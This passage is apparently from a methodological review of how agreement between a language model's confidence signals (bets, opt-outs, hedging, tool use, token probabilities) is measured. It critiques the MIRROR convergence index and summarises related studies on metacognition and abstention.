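In the worked example, the bets differ on all 15 pairs of items and the opt-outs differ on nine. Eight of those nine pairs are concordant, and one is discordant because the model bet more on item 3 than on item 4 but skipped item 3 and answered item 4. Tau-b for bets and opt-outs is therefore (8 − 1) / √(15 × 9) = 0.60. The mean tau-b over the three pairs of channels is 0.35, compared with 0.41 for Spearman's correlation.

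Ties are common when channels have few possible values. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* uses tau-b because it compares pairs of models by the difference in their yes/no confidence, which can only be −1, 0 or 1. A small gap between tau-b and Spearman's correlation also suggests many ties. Kendall's coefficient is usually about two thirds of Spearman's for two weakly related signals without ties, but tau-b and Spearman's correlation are identical for two yes/no signals. Wang calculated the MCI both ways for eight models, and the results never differed by more than 0.014, even for the model with the highest value, 0.356. Wang doesn't specify which version of Kendall's coefficient was used, but if it was tau-b, most of the signals probably had many ties.

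Neither coefficient fully corrects for a coarse channel. If the model in the example had answered exactly the three items with the highest bets, the opt-out and the bets would not have contradicted each other on any item, but Spearman's correlation would have been only 0.88 and tau-b only 0.77.

Two yes/no channels have a similar problem when their yes-rates differ. If one gives a yes on 50% of the items and the other on 90%, their Spearman correlation cannot exceed 0.33, even if every item with a yes from the first also has a yes from the second. The tetrachoric correlation avoids this limit by assuming that each answer comes from a hidden, normally distributed signal and is yes when the signal exceeds a threshold. Each channel's yes-rate determines its threshold. The researcher then finds the correlation between the hidden signals that reproduces the share of items with two yeses. For example,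 if each channel gives a yes on half the items and both give a yes on a third of all items, the tetrachoric correlation is 0.5, while Spearman's is 0.33.

The assumption that the hidden signals are normally distributed may be wrong, and the yes/no answers of two channels are not enough to check it. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* used tetrachoric correlations between the confidence judgements of 20 models. On its mathematics and coding benchmarks, some of the resulting matrices had negative eigenvalues, which a true correlation matrix cannot have. The paper attributes this to the normality assumption and treats these results as exploratory. Sampling error alone can also produce negative eigenvalues when each correlation is estimated separately.

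Cohen's kappa applies to two channels that sort items into the same categories. If *p*ₒ is the share of items on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance from how often each channel uses each category,

kappa = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

To use kappa with bets, a researcher has to decide which bets count as confident, and that choice can change kappa even when the model's behaviour is the same. In the worked example, if bets of at least 6 count as confident, the bets and the opt-outs agree on four of six items and kappa is 0.33. Lowering the minimum to 5 raises kappa to 0.67, because item 4 then counts as confident in both channels.

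Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of channels, allows gaps in the table, and lets the researcher weight disagreements by seriousness, so that "certain" against "likely" can count for less than "certain" against "no idea". Like kappa, it requires all channels to use the same scale, so it suits a comparison of two wordings of a request for a confidence label better than a comparison of bets with hedges.

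The intraclass correlation is useful when the values themselves matter. Suppose a model states confidences of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 for three items under one prompt, and 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 under another. The order is the same, so Spearman's correlation is 1. The version of the intraclass correlation that requires equal values is 0.67, because the second prompt raises every answer by 0.2. Another version ignores constant differences and is 1. Using the stated probabilities to make decisions requires equal values, but self-knowledge requires only the right order. Min-max scaling would turn both sets of answers into 0, 0.5 and 1, which removes the difference that the stricter version measures.

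### Kendall's W and the lowest possible mean

Kendall's W measures the agreement of all channels together. The researcher adds up each item's ranks across the channels. If the channels agree, some items have very high totals and others very low ones, but if they disagree, high and low ranks cancel out and the totals are similar. W is the spread of these totals divided by the largest spread possible. For *k* channels and *n* items without ties,

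W = 12*S* / (*k*²(*n*³ − *n*)),

where *S* is the sum of the squared differences between the totals and their mean.

W is closely related to the mean correlation. Suppose we rescale each channel's ranks to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and write *r* for the mean of the pairwise correlations. The variance of the sum of the *k* channels consists of *k* variances of 1 and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances with a mean of *r*:

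Var(sum) = *k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*r*.

The largest possible value is *k*², when every correlation is 1. Dividing by this gives W = (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*, or equivalently

*r* = (*k*W − 1) / (*k* − 1).

With *k* channels, the mean *r* cannot be lower than −1/(*k* − 1), because a variance cannot be negative. This minimum is −1 for two channels, −0.5 for three, and −0.25 for the five in the MCI. It moves toward zero as channels are added because two channels that both rank the items in the opposite order to a third must agree with each other.

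According to *Compatible Matrices of Spearman's Rank Correlation* (2018), any valid matrix of ordinary correlations for up to nine continuous variables is also a valid matrix of Spearman correlations. Five channels could therefore reach −0.25 in principle, although the limits are tighter for channels with only a few possible values.

The scale of the MCI is therefore lopsided. With five channels, an MCI of −0.1 is 40% of the way from zero to the strongest possible disagreement, even though it looks close to zero. W is also easy to misread. It runs from 0 to 1, and with five channels a W of 0.2 corresponds to a mean correlation of zero, which is what unrelated channels would produce on average.

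*Multivariate Spearman's rho for aggregating ranks using copulas* (2014) describes another way to extend Spearman's correlation to several rankings. It measures how strongly the rankings tend to be high together or low together, with a separate version for each, rather than averaging over pairs. A researcher could use the two versions to check whether channels agree mainly on high-confidence items or low-confidence ones. The statistic's maximum is also 1, and its minimum also approaches zero as the number of rankings grows, but its values are not interchangeable with those of the MCI.

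With ties, the exact relationship between W and the mean correlation no longer holds. In the worked example, the rank totals are 16.5, 12, 11.5, 11.5, 5 and 6.5, so *S* is 86.5 and the formula above gives a W of 0.55. This converts to a mean correlation of 0.32, well below the 0.41 calculated directly. With the standard correction for ties, W is 0.61, which converts to 0.41. Software may not make this correction automatically. *KendallW*, the documentation for a function in the R programming language, recommends the correction when there are ties, but the function only displays a warning unless the user requests it.

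### What an average hides

Suppose the three channels that offer points (the bet, the opt-out and the choice of task) correlate with one another at 0.8. Tool use and hedging also correlate with each other at 0.8, but neither correlates with the other three.

| | Bet | Opt-out | Choice of task | Tool use | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | 1 | | | | |
| Opt-out | 0.8 | 1 | | | |
| Choice of task | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | | |
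| Tool use | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| Hedging | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

Four of the ten correlations are 0.8 and six are 0, so the MCI is 3.2 / 10 = 0.32. A model in which all ten correlations were 0.32 would have the same MCI. A single common cause could explain the agreement among all five channels in that model, but not in the model in the table, where the two groups of channels are uncorrelated with each other. There, the bet, the opt-out and the choice of task might all reflect how the model reacts to points, while tool use and hedging might reflect a cautious style of writing.

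When there are no ties, Kendall's W depends only on the mean, so it is 0.456 for both models. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of a questionnaire's internal consistency, has the same weakness. Its standardized version is 0.70 for both models, which many researchers would accept as evidence that the five channels belong together.

A researcher can use eigenvalues to distinguish the two models, but needs to look at more than the largest one. The first eigenvalue of a correlation matrix, divided by the number of channels, is the largest share of the channels' total variation that any single weighted combination of them can capture. This share is 0.456 for the model with ten correlations of 0.32 and 0.52 for the model with two groups, so by this measure alone, the model with two groups would seem to have more agreement. The difference in structure is clear from the second eigenvalue, whose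 share is 0.36 for the model with two groups and only 0.14 for the other.

*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* found a similar pattern across models instead of channels. The two largest eigenvalues had shares of 0.36 and 0.31 for questions about legal contracts, compared with 0.48 and 0.17 for MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in many subjects. The paper warns that models that answer yes to nearly everything or nearly nothing can inflate the second eigenvalue, so the legal result might not reflect two separate causes.

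The first eigenvalue's share exceeds 1/*k* even for random signals, because chance correlations give some combination of the channels slightly more variation. To allow for this, the researchers shuffled each model's judgements across the items 100 times, which kept its yes-rate but broke any connection with the other models. They counted an eigenvalue as signal only if it exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled results. The same procedure works for channels, with each column shuffled separately.

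The method of averaging also matters when the correlations differ. For the model with two groups, the mean correlation is 0.32 but the median is 0. Some researchers apply Fisher's transformation, which stretches the scale near 1 and −1, then average the transformed correlations and convert the average back. This would give 0.41. For the model with ten equal correlations, all three methods give 0.32.

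Adding a near-copy of an existing channel can also raise a mean over pairs. If each pair among four channels correlates at 0.2, the index is 0.2. Adding a reworded betting prompt that correlates at 0.9 with the original bet and at 0.2 with the other three channels raises the index to 0.27, though the model's self-knowledge has not changed.

Publishing the full matrix solves most of these problems. For five channels it contains only ten numbers, and readers can use it to look for groups, calculate a different average, or leave out a channel they distrust. For example, in the model with two groups, leaving out hedging raises the index to 0.40 and leaving out the bet lowers it to 0.27. In the model with equal correlations, neither change affects the index.

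### Signed and absolute correlations

Wang keeps the sign of each correlation in the MCI, but not in a related measure, the Transfer Influence Index. That index correlates a model's accuracy in a domain, such as arithmetic, with its confidence signals on tasks that implicitly need the same skill, and averages the absolute values over the channels. Wang treats the sign differently because the index is meant to detect any systematic relationship, while the MCI has to distinguish agreement from systematic disagreement.

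Suppose a model bets high and rarely skips on the same items, but also hedges most on them. After reversing the hedges, the three correlations might be 0.6, −0.6 and −0.6, which have a signed mean of −0.2 and an absolute mean of 0.6. The absolute mean is high because the channels share information about the items, which someone could use after learning that this model hedges more when it is more confident, while the signed mean is low because the channels disagree about which items the model is confident on. The first eigenvalue, like the absolute mean, doesn't reflect this disagreement, because reversing a channel leaves all the eigenvalues unchanged.

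Taking absolute values also biases the average upward. When two signals are unrelated, positive and negative chance correlations cancel out in a signed average but add up in an absolute one. With *n* independent tasks, the expected absolute correlation between unrelated signals is about 0.8 / √(*n* − 1). Wang used about 150 transfer tasks for each model, so the expected value is about 0.065. The Transfer Influence Index ranged from 0.019 to 0.175 across 11 models, three of which scored below 0.065. Zero is therefore the wrong baseline for an absolute index, although it is the right one for the MCI.

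### A channel that never varies

If a model answers every item, its opt-out score doesn't vary. The score's correlation with any other channel and its min-max scaling are then both undefined, because each requires dividing zero by zero. As a result, four of the ten correlations in the MCI are missing.

The researcher could average the remaining six or count the missing four as 0. If the remaining six are all 0.5, averaging them gives an index of 0.5, while counting the missing four as 0 gives 0.3. Counting them as 0 treats the opt-out as if it disagreed with the other channels, but a channel that never varies provides no evidence either way. Given MIRROR's payoffs, a model may always answer because it had a better than even chance of being right on every item. Averaging the remaining six avoids this mistake, but the result covers only four channels, so it can't be compared with another model's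 five-channel MCI.

The safest option is to report the five-channel index as undefined and give the four-channel result separately, under a rule chosen before seeing the data. Wang did something similar for tasks that combine two domains, keeping the result for one of the 15 models only as a diagnostic because that model was "variance-degenerate".

A channel that hardly varies can be more misleading than one that never does, because its correlations can be computed but depend on very few items. If a model skips 3 of 200 items, those three determine all four of the opt-out's correlations. Reporting how many items have each channel's most common value would warn readers of this. Missing replies also leave gaps in the table, but they need different treatment, because the model might have shown confidence or doubt if the reply had been usable.

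### Items, domains or models

The rows of the table can be items, domains or models, and the correlation measures something different in each case. To compare domains, a researcher could average each channel over all the arithmetic questions, all the social questions and so on, then correlate the averages across domains. To compare models, the researcher could average each channel over the whole test for each model, then correlate the averages across models.

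| Rows | What a high correlation means |
|---|---|
| Items | The channels agree on which questions the model is sure about |
| Domains | The channels agree on which subjects the model is sure about |
| Models | The channels agree on which models are generally more confident |

The correlation between two channels can differ greatly depending on whether it is computed across domain averages, across all items, or within a single domain. Suppose that half the variation in each channel comes from differences between domains, on which the channels agree perfectly, and that within each domain the channels are unrelated. The Pearson correlation will be close to 1 across domain averages if each domain has many items, 0.5 across all items, and 0 within a single domain. The model's signals could then show that it is better at arithmetic than at spatial puzzles, but they wouldn't help predict which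 of two arithmetic questions it is more likely to get right.

Wang asks whether the channels agree on "which questions are hard for this model", so the rows of the MCI are questions. The formula does not specify whether to correlate all the questions at once or to correlate them within each domain and average the results, although Wang's formula for the gap between betting accuracy and natural accuracy does average over the eight domains. For the model in the example above, this choice between the two methods would determine whether the two channels contributed a correlation of 0.5 or 0.

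Correlations across models are the weakest evidence of self-knowledge. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, models that said yes more often than others on one benchmark tended to do so on the rest, with a median correlation of about 0.5 between benchmarks. But a model's average confidence poorly predicted its average accuracy. If several channels reflected this general tendency to say yes, they would agree on which models were confident even if none of them distinguished any single model's right answers from its wrong ones.

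The number of rows also limits the precision of the result. Spearman's correlation between two unrelated rankings of *n* rows has a standard deviation of 1 / √(*n* − 1). This is 0.014 for MIRROR's 5,000 questions, 0.26 for its 16 models and 0.38 for its eight domains, so a single correlation of 0.3 across the eight domains could easily be due to chance.

### Intervals

The mean of ten correlations is more stable than any one of them. If five channels rank *n* items independently, the index has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 / √(10(*n* − 1)), which is 0.022 for 200 items. For the three channels and six items of the worked example, the standard deviation is 1 / √(3 × 5) = 0.26, so the index of 0.41 is only about 1.6 standard deviations above zero. These figures apply to unrelated channels. When the channels agree, the uncertainty depends on the strength and pattern of the correlations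 and is easier to estimate by resampling.

The usual method is the bootstrap. A program draws 200 items at random from a 200-item test, with replacement, so some items appear several times and others not at all. Each item keeps its signals from all five channels. The program ranks the values again, recalculates the ten correlations and their mean, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form a simple interval for the index. A refined version, bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa), adjusts the limits when the results are biased or skewed. Wang used BCa intervals with 10,000 repetitions for other measures in MIRROR, including the error in models' predictions about tasks that combine two domains, but gives the MCI values without intervals.

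The spread of the ten correlations can't replace resampling, because it measures how much the pairs of channels differ from one another, not how much the index would change with new items. In the model with two groups of channels, dividing the correlations' standard deviation by √10 gives a "standard error" of 0.13, whether the test had 20 items or 5,000. In the model where all ten correlations are 0.32, the same calculation gives 0.

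If the questions come in groups, such as variations on one template, the program should draw whole groups, because treating near-identical questions as separate evidence makes the interval too narrow. To compare two models that answered the same items, it should use the same draw for both and calculate an interval for the difference between their indices. A channel that hardly varies in the original data may not vary at all in some draws. For example, if a model skipped 3 of 200 items, about 5% of the draws will contain none of the three, and the opt-out's correlations will be undefined in those draws. The program needs to handle them by the same rule it uses for undefined correlations in the original data.

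Such an interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of items. Rewording the betting prompt, or rerunning the same prompts with randomly sampled replies, could change the index by more than the interval suggests. The researcher can measure that change only by collecting the signals again.

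## What have studies with several channels found?

Studies that measure a model's confidence through several channels have mostly found weak agreement between the channels. MIRROR's index was close to zero for most of the models with enough data to calculate it. Studies that compare what models say with what they then do have found anything from close agreement to almost none, and differences in study design could explain much of that range.

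### MIRROR's design and index values

The MCI comes from the first of MIRROR's eight experiments. Wang used 5,000 multiple-choice questions, 625 in each of eight domains: arithmetic, spatial, temporal, linguistic, logical, social, factual and procedural. The 16 models came from eight developers and ranged from 3 billion to 671 billion parameters. The main experiments ran at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next word.

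Sending 5,000 questions to 16 models through five channels would produce 400,000 replies. Wang counts about 250,000 replies across all eight experiments after filtering, so some models must lack usable replies to some questions in at least one channel. The results don't include how many questions each MCI value is based on.

The table below gives the MCI and two other measures for the same models. Accuracy was measured with a prompt containing only the question. The confident failure rate comes from a later experiment with two-part tasks, in which a model could proceed alone, use a tool or defer. It is the share of parts from the model's weaker domains on which the model proceeded alone and was wrong.

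| Model | MCI | Accuracy | Confident failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.356 | 0.437 | 0.387 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.165 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.110 | 0.392 | 0.613 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.096 | 0.280 | 0.657 |
| Mistral Large | 0.071 | 0.349 | 0.907 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.012 | 0.414 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.031 | 0.388 | 0.787 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.061 | 0.513 | 0.937 |

The mean MCI is 0.09. If a single common cause affected all five channels equally, this would mean that it accounted for 9% of the variation in each channel's ranks, and the rest came from the channel itself or from chance. For DeepSeek-R1, it would account for 36%.

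Only seven of the eight models in the table are among the 16 that Wang lists as tested. Wang writes elsewhere in the preprint that the eighth, Qwen3 235B, was excluded because every request to it failed, but a model that never replied can't have an MCI. The notes on the data set recommend leaving it out of the final experiment in particular, so perhaps its requests failed only there. The other nine tested models have no MCI value because the table covers only models with "sufficient multi-channel records", a criterion that Wang doesn't define. If models were left out because one of their channels rarely gave a usable reply, the eight in the table may not be typical.

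The preprint lists NeurIPS 2026, a machine learning conference, as its venue, but its acknowledgements are still redacted for review, so it appears to be a submission. Nothing in it shows that the conference has accepted it.

### Do the values show genuine agreement?

Wang observes that the MCI "is nonzero and varies across models", and takes this as a sign of genuine agreement about which questions are hard. But an index calculated from random numbers would also be nonzero and vary across models. Two of the eight values are negative, which means those models' channels disagreed slightly more than they agreed.

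The table has no intervals, so readers need the number of questions to judge whether the small values differ from chance. For five unrelated channels, the index has a standard deviation of 1 / √(10(*n* − 1)), where *n* is the number of questions.

| Questions per model | Standard deviation for unrelated channels | Models more than two standard deviations from zero |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.045 | The top four |
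| 200 | 0.022 | All except Llama 3.1 70B and 8B |
| 5,000 | 0.0045 | All eight |

DeepSeek-R1's channels agree more than chance would explain in all three cases. Without the number of questions, it's impossible to tell whether the channels of Llama 3.1 70B and 8B do too. Llama 3.1 405B's value of 0.110 could also come from two correlations of 0.55 and eight of 0, but Wang doesn't report the ten correlations for any model.

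Kendall's tau gives nearly the same values and ranks the models in the same order, but both coefficients use the same replies and so contain the same noise.

Wang also recalculated the index with one channel left out and compared the new ranking of the models with the original. The rank correlation was 0.771 without the bet, 0.793 without the plain-question channel that supplies the hedging counts, and 0.701 without a channel labelled "layer2", a name that isn't in Wang's list of channels. Leaving out the bet changed the sign of the index for one model. Wang concludes that no single channel drives the ranking.

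Correlations of this size are to be expected even if the differences between models are pure noise, because the two versions of the index overlap. Leaving out one of five channels removes four of the ten correlations and keeps six. Suppose that all ten vary randomly and independently from model to model, each with variance *v*. The sum of the ten then has variance 10*v*, the sum of the remaining six has variance 6*v*, and their covariance is 6*v*. The correlation between them is

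6 / √(10 × 6) = 0.77,

or about 0.76 as a rank correlation. If some models had generally consistent channels and others didn't, the remaining six correlations would predict the missing four, and the result would be closer to 1. The three reported values are too imprecise to prove that the differences between models are noise, but they aren't evidence that the differences are stable.

The three values also can't come from the eight models in the table. For eight models without ties, Spearman's correlation is 1 − *D*/84, where *D* is the sum of the squared differences in rank and is always even. The possible values closest to 0.771 are 0.762 and 0.786. For 14 models, the formula is 1 − *D*/455, and *D* values of 104, 94 and 136 give 0.771, 0.793 and 0.701. Wang describes the MCI as stable for 14 models in a different experiment, on tasks that combine two domains. The channel-removal checks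 therefore probably belong to that experiment, which would leave the eight published values without any such check.

The results for the confident failure rate are more encouraging. Among the seven models with both measures, DeepSeek-R1 has the highest MCI and the lowest failure rate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro has the lowest MCI and the highest failure rate. The rank correlation is −0.71, and a negative correlation is expected if channels agree more in models that recognise their limits. With only seven models, though, unrelated measures would correlate at least this strongly in one direction or the other almost one time in ten, so more models would be needed to confirm the relationship. The failure rate also depends on a model's accuracy and on how readily it proceeds without help.

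### Stated confidence against signals the model doesn't state

Researchers can read some signals without asking the model for its confidence. These signals often separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does.

Ghosh and colleagues recorded stated confidence, the consensus among ten sampled answers and the output of a probe for five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They used six sets of 500 questions. Three sets tested factual recall, one with questions about popular subjects, one about obscure subjects, and one with deliberately hard short questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. The other three tested mathematics, from school word problems to difficult competition problems.

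The rank correlation between stated confidence and the probe was 0.086 on the test questions from all the sets combined. It rose to 0.83 after the researchers calibrated each signal separately for each model and set, mostly because some combinations of model and set were harder than others.

To compare how much each signal revealed about correctness, the researchers split the Brier score into three parts:

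Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the calibration error, so lower is better. The researchers calculate resolution by grouping the items by confidence, squaring the difference between each group's success rate and the overall success rate, and averaging the results, weighted by group size. Uncertainty is *y*(1 − *y*), where *y* is the overall success rate. It is the Brier score of a forecaster who always reports *y*, and no signal can have a resolution above it. On the 842 test questions with all three signals, *y* was 0.28, so uncertainty was 0.20.

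| Signal | Reliability | Resolution | Resolution as a share of uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.002 | 0.032 | 16% | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.002 | 0.052 | 25% | 0.152 |
| Consensus among samples | 0.008 | 0.064 | 31% | 0.147 |

The consensus had the worst calibration but the best Brier score, because its higher resolution outweighed the calibration error. Generating ten answers took about ten times as much compute.

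The 842 questions come from only ten of the 30 combinations of model and question set. The researchers dropped stated confidence where it had fewer than three distinct values. This excluded all six question sets for the untuned 7B model, which used essentially two labels, CERTAIN and NO_IDEA. The comparison therefore omits some of the cases where stated confidence was least informative, which may make stated confidence look better than it was.

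Ghosh and colleagues also counted the questions on which stated confidence and consensus fell on opposite sides of 0.5. Consensus was above 0.5 and stated confidence below it on 86 questions, while the reverse was true on nine. This imbalance is weak evidence that the models understate their confidence, because in nine of the ten combinations calibrated stated confidence never rose above 0.5, so the reverse was impossible there. The average difference between the two signals was −0.006.

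Larger models show a similar ranking of signals. Kumaran tested four models without extended reasoning, including GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 4 31B, on two multiple-choice benchmarks. The probability a model gave its chosen option predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for confidence labels and 0.51 to 0.68 for numerical confidence ratings.

For reasoning models, the ranking was less clear. Stated confidence did better than the option's probability in four of seven comparisons. A reasoning model has often settled on an option in the text before its final answer, so the probability of the final letter captures only a small part of its uncertainty. Token probability is therefore a poor benchmark for the other channels in these models.

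### Stated confidence against the decision to answer

Kumaran separated confidence from decisions in two phases. In the first, a model answered a question and stated its confidence in that answer without being told that a decision would follow. In the second, it was shown its answer again and either committed to it or abstained. Committing would show the answer to a fictitious user, while abstaining would replace it with "I don't know".

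Kumaran then calculated two AUROCs for the same stated confidence. One measured how well it separated the answers the model later committed to from those it withheld, and the other measured how well it separated right answers from wrong ones. Across 46 comparisons, covering eight models, four benchmarks, two wordings of the decision prompt and two confidence formats, the AUROC for the decision averaged 0.16 higher than the AUROC for correctness. For token probabilities, the average difference was indistinguishable from zero.

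The difference doesn't by itself show that stated confidence measures something other than correctness. Suppose a model abstains whenever its confidence is below 60. Its confidence then predicts every decision, but it predicts correctness imperfectly because some confident answers are wrong. The AUROC is therefore higher for the decision even if the confidence is only an imperfect estimate of correctness.

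To examine this possibility, Kumaran used regression to remove the part of stated confidence that token probability could predict. In the four models without extended reasoning, the remainder predicted the decision with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, close to chance. Kumaran attributes the remainder's link with the decision to readiness to commit. A simpler explanation may be that the model misjudges a particular answer in the same way each time it sees it, which would also raise a convergence index.

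*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports that models use confidence when they decide whether to answer. GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 80 billion answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on SimpleQA, then saw the same questions again with a fifth option for abstaining. Confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second. Its effect was about ten times as large as those of the alternatives the researchers considered, which included the question's difficulty, its semantic features and how easily relevant text could be retrieved. Token probability and stated confidence each improved the prediction beyond what the other achieved alone, although stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

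The researchers also changed Gemma's activations directly. They found a direction that distinguished high-confidence from low-confidence answers, then added it to the activations or subtracted it from them while the model answered 500 questions. The model abstained less often when they raised its confidence and more often when they lowered it.

This is good evidence that the direction influences the decision, but weaker evidence that it represents the model's chance of being right. The researchers measured confidence on each question as the calibrated probability of the best answer minus that of the option to abstain, then built the direction by contrasting 25 questions where this difference was large with 25 where it was small. The direction therefore partly reflects whether the model leaned toward answering or abstaining. All 50 answers were correct, so accuracy didn't affect the contrast,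 but the direction also wasn't built to separate right answers from wrong ones.

Moon found a much weaker relationship in the 12 versions of small open models. Each model answered a question with abstention forbidden, then stated its probability of being right. In a separate prompt, Moon asked the question again and gave a threshold below which the model should abstain. Models should answer nearly every question for which their stated probability exceeded the threshold and almost none of the others. In the ten versions with enough data, they answered only 6.2 percentage points more often above the threshold than below it (95% interval 2.9 to 9.5).

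Some decisions were also inconsistent with each other. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 0.5 should also decline it at 0.9 if its estimate of its chances hasn't changed. On average, the models broke this rule at least once across five thresholds on 13.5% of questions, and one version did so on 40%. The models always picked their most probable next word, so random sampling can't explain this, but changing the threshold in the prompt might have changed their estimates.

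Moon also tested whether the models declined the right questions. For a model that abstained on 100 questions, Moon compared those with the 100 questions that had the lowest P(True), the model's own probability that its answer was correct. Per 100 abstentions, the models declined about seven more questions they could have answered correctly than the P(True) rule would have (interval 1 to 12). This suggests that the models didn't use all the information in P(True) when deciding whether to answer. But the result ranged from 29 fewer to 19 more across the 12 versions, and the average was close to one when Moon used only questions on which the answer hadn't changed between prompts. Moon found no clear difference when the comparison used P(IK), which a model gives before answering.

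### Stated confidence against other actions

Models can also act on doubt in ways other than abstaining. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) compared the confidence of seven models with their bets, their use of a search tool and their replies to a user who challenged them. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, two versions of Gemini 2.5 and three open models with about 8 to 22 billion parameters.

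For the bets, the researchers used 366 questions about future events from Metaculus, a forecasting website. They first measured each model's probability that an event would happen, either as a stated number or from the probabilities of the replies "T" and "F". In another prompt, they gave the model a market probability and asked it to bet up to $100 to maximize its expected utility. A model should bet on Yes if its own probability is above the market's and on No if it is below. No model did this on more than 79% of the questions, and the GPT models bet on the wrong side more often than the right one. All the models except Gemma 2 picked the right side in each version of a simpler test with a fair coin, so most of them understood the task.

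The market probability was new information, but it doesn't easily explain these results. Suppose a model first gives an event a 70% chance and then learns that the market gives it 45%. If it moves partway toward the market, to 60%, it should bet less, but still on Yes. A bet on No would make sense only if its estimate fell below 45%. This can easily happen when the two probabilities start close together, and the match rate counts such near misses the same as clear contradictions. The prompt may also have affected the results, since the forecasting prompt that Pal and colleagues print contains one sample bet, on Yes, while the coin prompt has one on each side.

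To test how models used a search tool, the study had them answer 400 trivia questions. In a separate conversation, they could answer or request a search that would be "reliably correct", and they were supposed to search only if unsure. To test how models responded to challenges, the study had a model answer questions from four benchmarks. The model then received a message such as "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect" and could keep or change its answer.

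Pal and colleagues sorted the questions into ten equal groups by confidence. They calculated how often the model skipped the search or kept its answer when challenged in each group, then computed the rank correlation between confidence and these rates. For the searches, the correlations were mostly positive but moderate, and close to zero for two combinations of model and confidence measure. For the challenges, the correlation with token probability averaged 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.88 for GPT-4o mini, but 0.44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B.

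Whether a model's decisions look sensible can depend on how the researcher measures its confidence. On SimpleQA, Llama's tendency to keep its answer had a correlation of 0.64 with the agreement among 100 sampled answers, and −0.89 with its token probability. Llama therefore tended to keep the answers it was surer of if confidence is measured by sampling, but to give them up if it is measured by token probability.

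Consistency with the model's actions averaged 0.61 for sampling, 0.47 for token probabilities and 0.36 for stated confidence across the experiments. These averages cover different tests, because the researchers used sampling only for the challenges and only with the three open models. Sampling still did better than token probabilities on those same tests and models, where token probabilities averaged 0.41. The researchers did not use stated confidence in the challenges, and its low average may reflect how badly the models bet.

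Across the seven models, consistency had an average correlation of 0.51 with task performance but only 0.17 with calibration. Pal and colleagues conclude that acting on one's confidence is a largely separate ability from being well calibrated. The weak relationship is unsurprising for the searches and challenges, because their consistency score depends only on the order of a model's confidence values, which constant overconfidence doesn't change.

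Wang also reports a gap between what models know and what they do. In the experiment with two-part tasks, the average confident failure rate, which counts only failures in weak domains, was 0.600. It was 0.605 when the prompt included the model's own scores from MIRROR, and 0.514 when the prompt also instructed the model to act on them. When an outside program used the scores to decide which parts the model should hand over, the rate fell to 0.143. Much of that last drop follows from the definition, since the program sent work in weak domains elsewhere. The comparison between the first two rates is more informative. Models shown their scores proceeded alone slightly less often (on 84.7% of the parts instead of 89.8%, averaged over 11 models), but their failure rate in weak domains did not fall.

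### Why the results differ

The studies measure agreement on different scales, which makes some of the conflicts look larger than they are.

| Source | Comparison | Does the model see its earlier answer when it acts? | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | Five channels with one another | No | Mean rank correlation across questions | −0.06 to 0.36 |
| Kumaran | Stated confidence and commitment | Yes | AUROC for the decision minus AUROC for correctness | 0.16 on average |
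| Moon | Stated confidence and answering | No | Difference in answer rates above and below a threshold | 6 points |
| Pal and colleagues | Confidence and bets | No | Share of bets on the side that fits the confidence | At most 79% |
| Pal and colleagues | Token probability and keeping an answer | Yes | Rank correlation across ten groups | 0.04 to 0.88 |

Grouping the questions can turn a weak correlation into a perfect one. Suppose questions are sorted into ten groups by the model's confidence, and the model keeps its answer on 50% of the questions in the lowest group, 52% in the next, and so on up to 68% in the highest. The rates rise at every step, so the correlation across the ten groups is 1, but across individual questions it is only 0.12. GPT-4o's 0.84 in the challenges therefore doesn't contradict MIRROR's low values.

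An AUROC can also look stronger than the equivalent correlation. If *A* is the AUROC of a confidence signal for the decision to answer, *q* is the share of questions on which the model abstains, and no two confidence values are tied, Spearman's correlation between the signal and the decision is

√3 × (2*A* − 1) × √(*q*(1 − *q*)).

An AUROC of 0.75 corresponds to a correlation of 0.43 if the model skips half the questions, and 0.26 if it skips a tenth. An index like the MCI will therefore be lower for a model that rarely skips questions than for one that skips more often, even if confidence separates skipped from answered questions equally well in both models.

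Moon's measure depends on the level of confidence as well as its order. Suppose a model states 99% for every question it later answers and 91% for every question it later declines. Its stated confidence predicts its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But both values are above a threshold of 0.75 or 0.9, so at those thresholds Moon's comparison would have no questions in the lower group. Most stated probabilities in Moon's experiment were close to the maximum, so the models may have ranked questions by confidence more consistently than the 6-point difference suggests.

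Some of the conflict remains after allowing for these differences in scale. In Kumaran's study, a model judged and then acted on one fixed answer, while in Moon's it answered the question again, and its answer may have changed. Fixing the answer removes that source of disagreement but doesn't guarantee agreement. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was shown its earlier answer when a user challenged that answer, but its token probabilities on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, had a correlation of −0.17 with its tendency to keep the answer.

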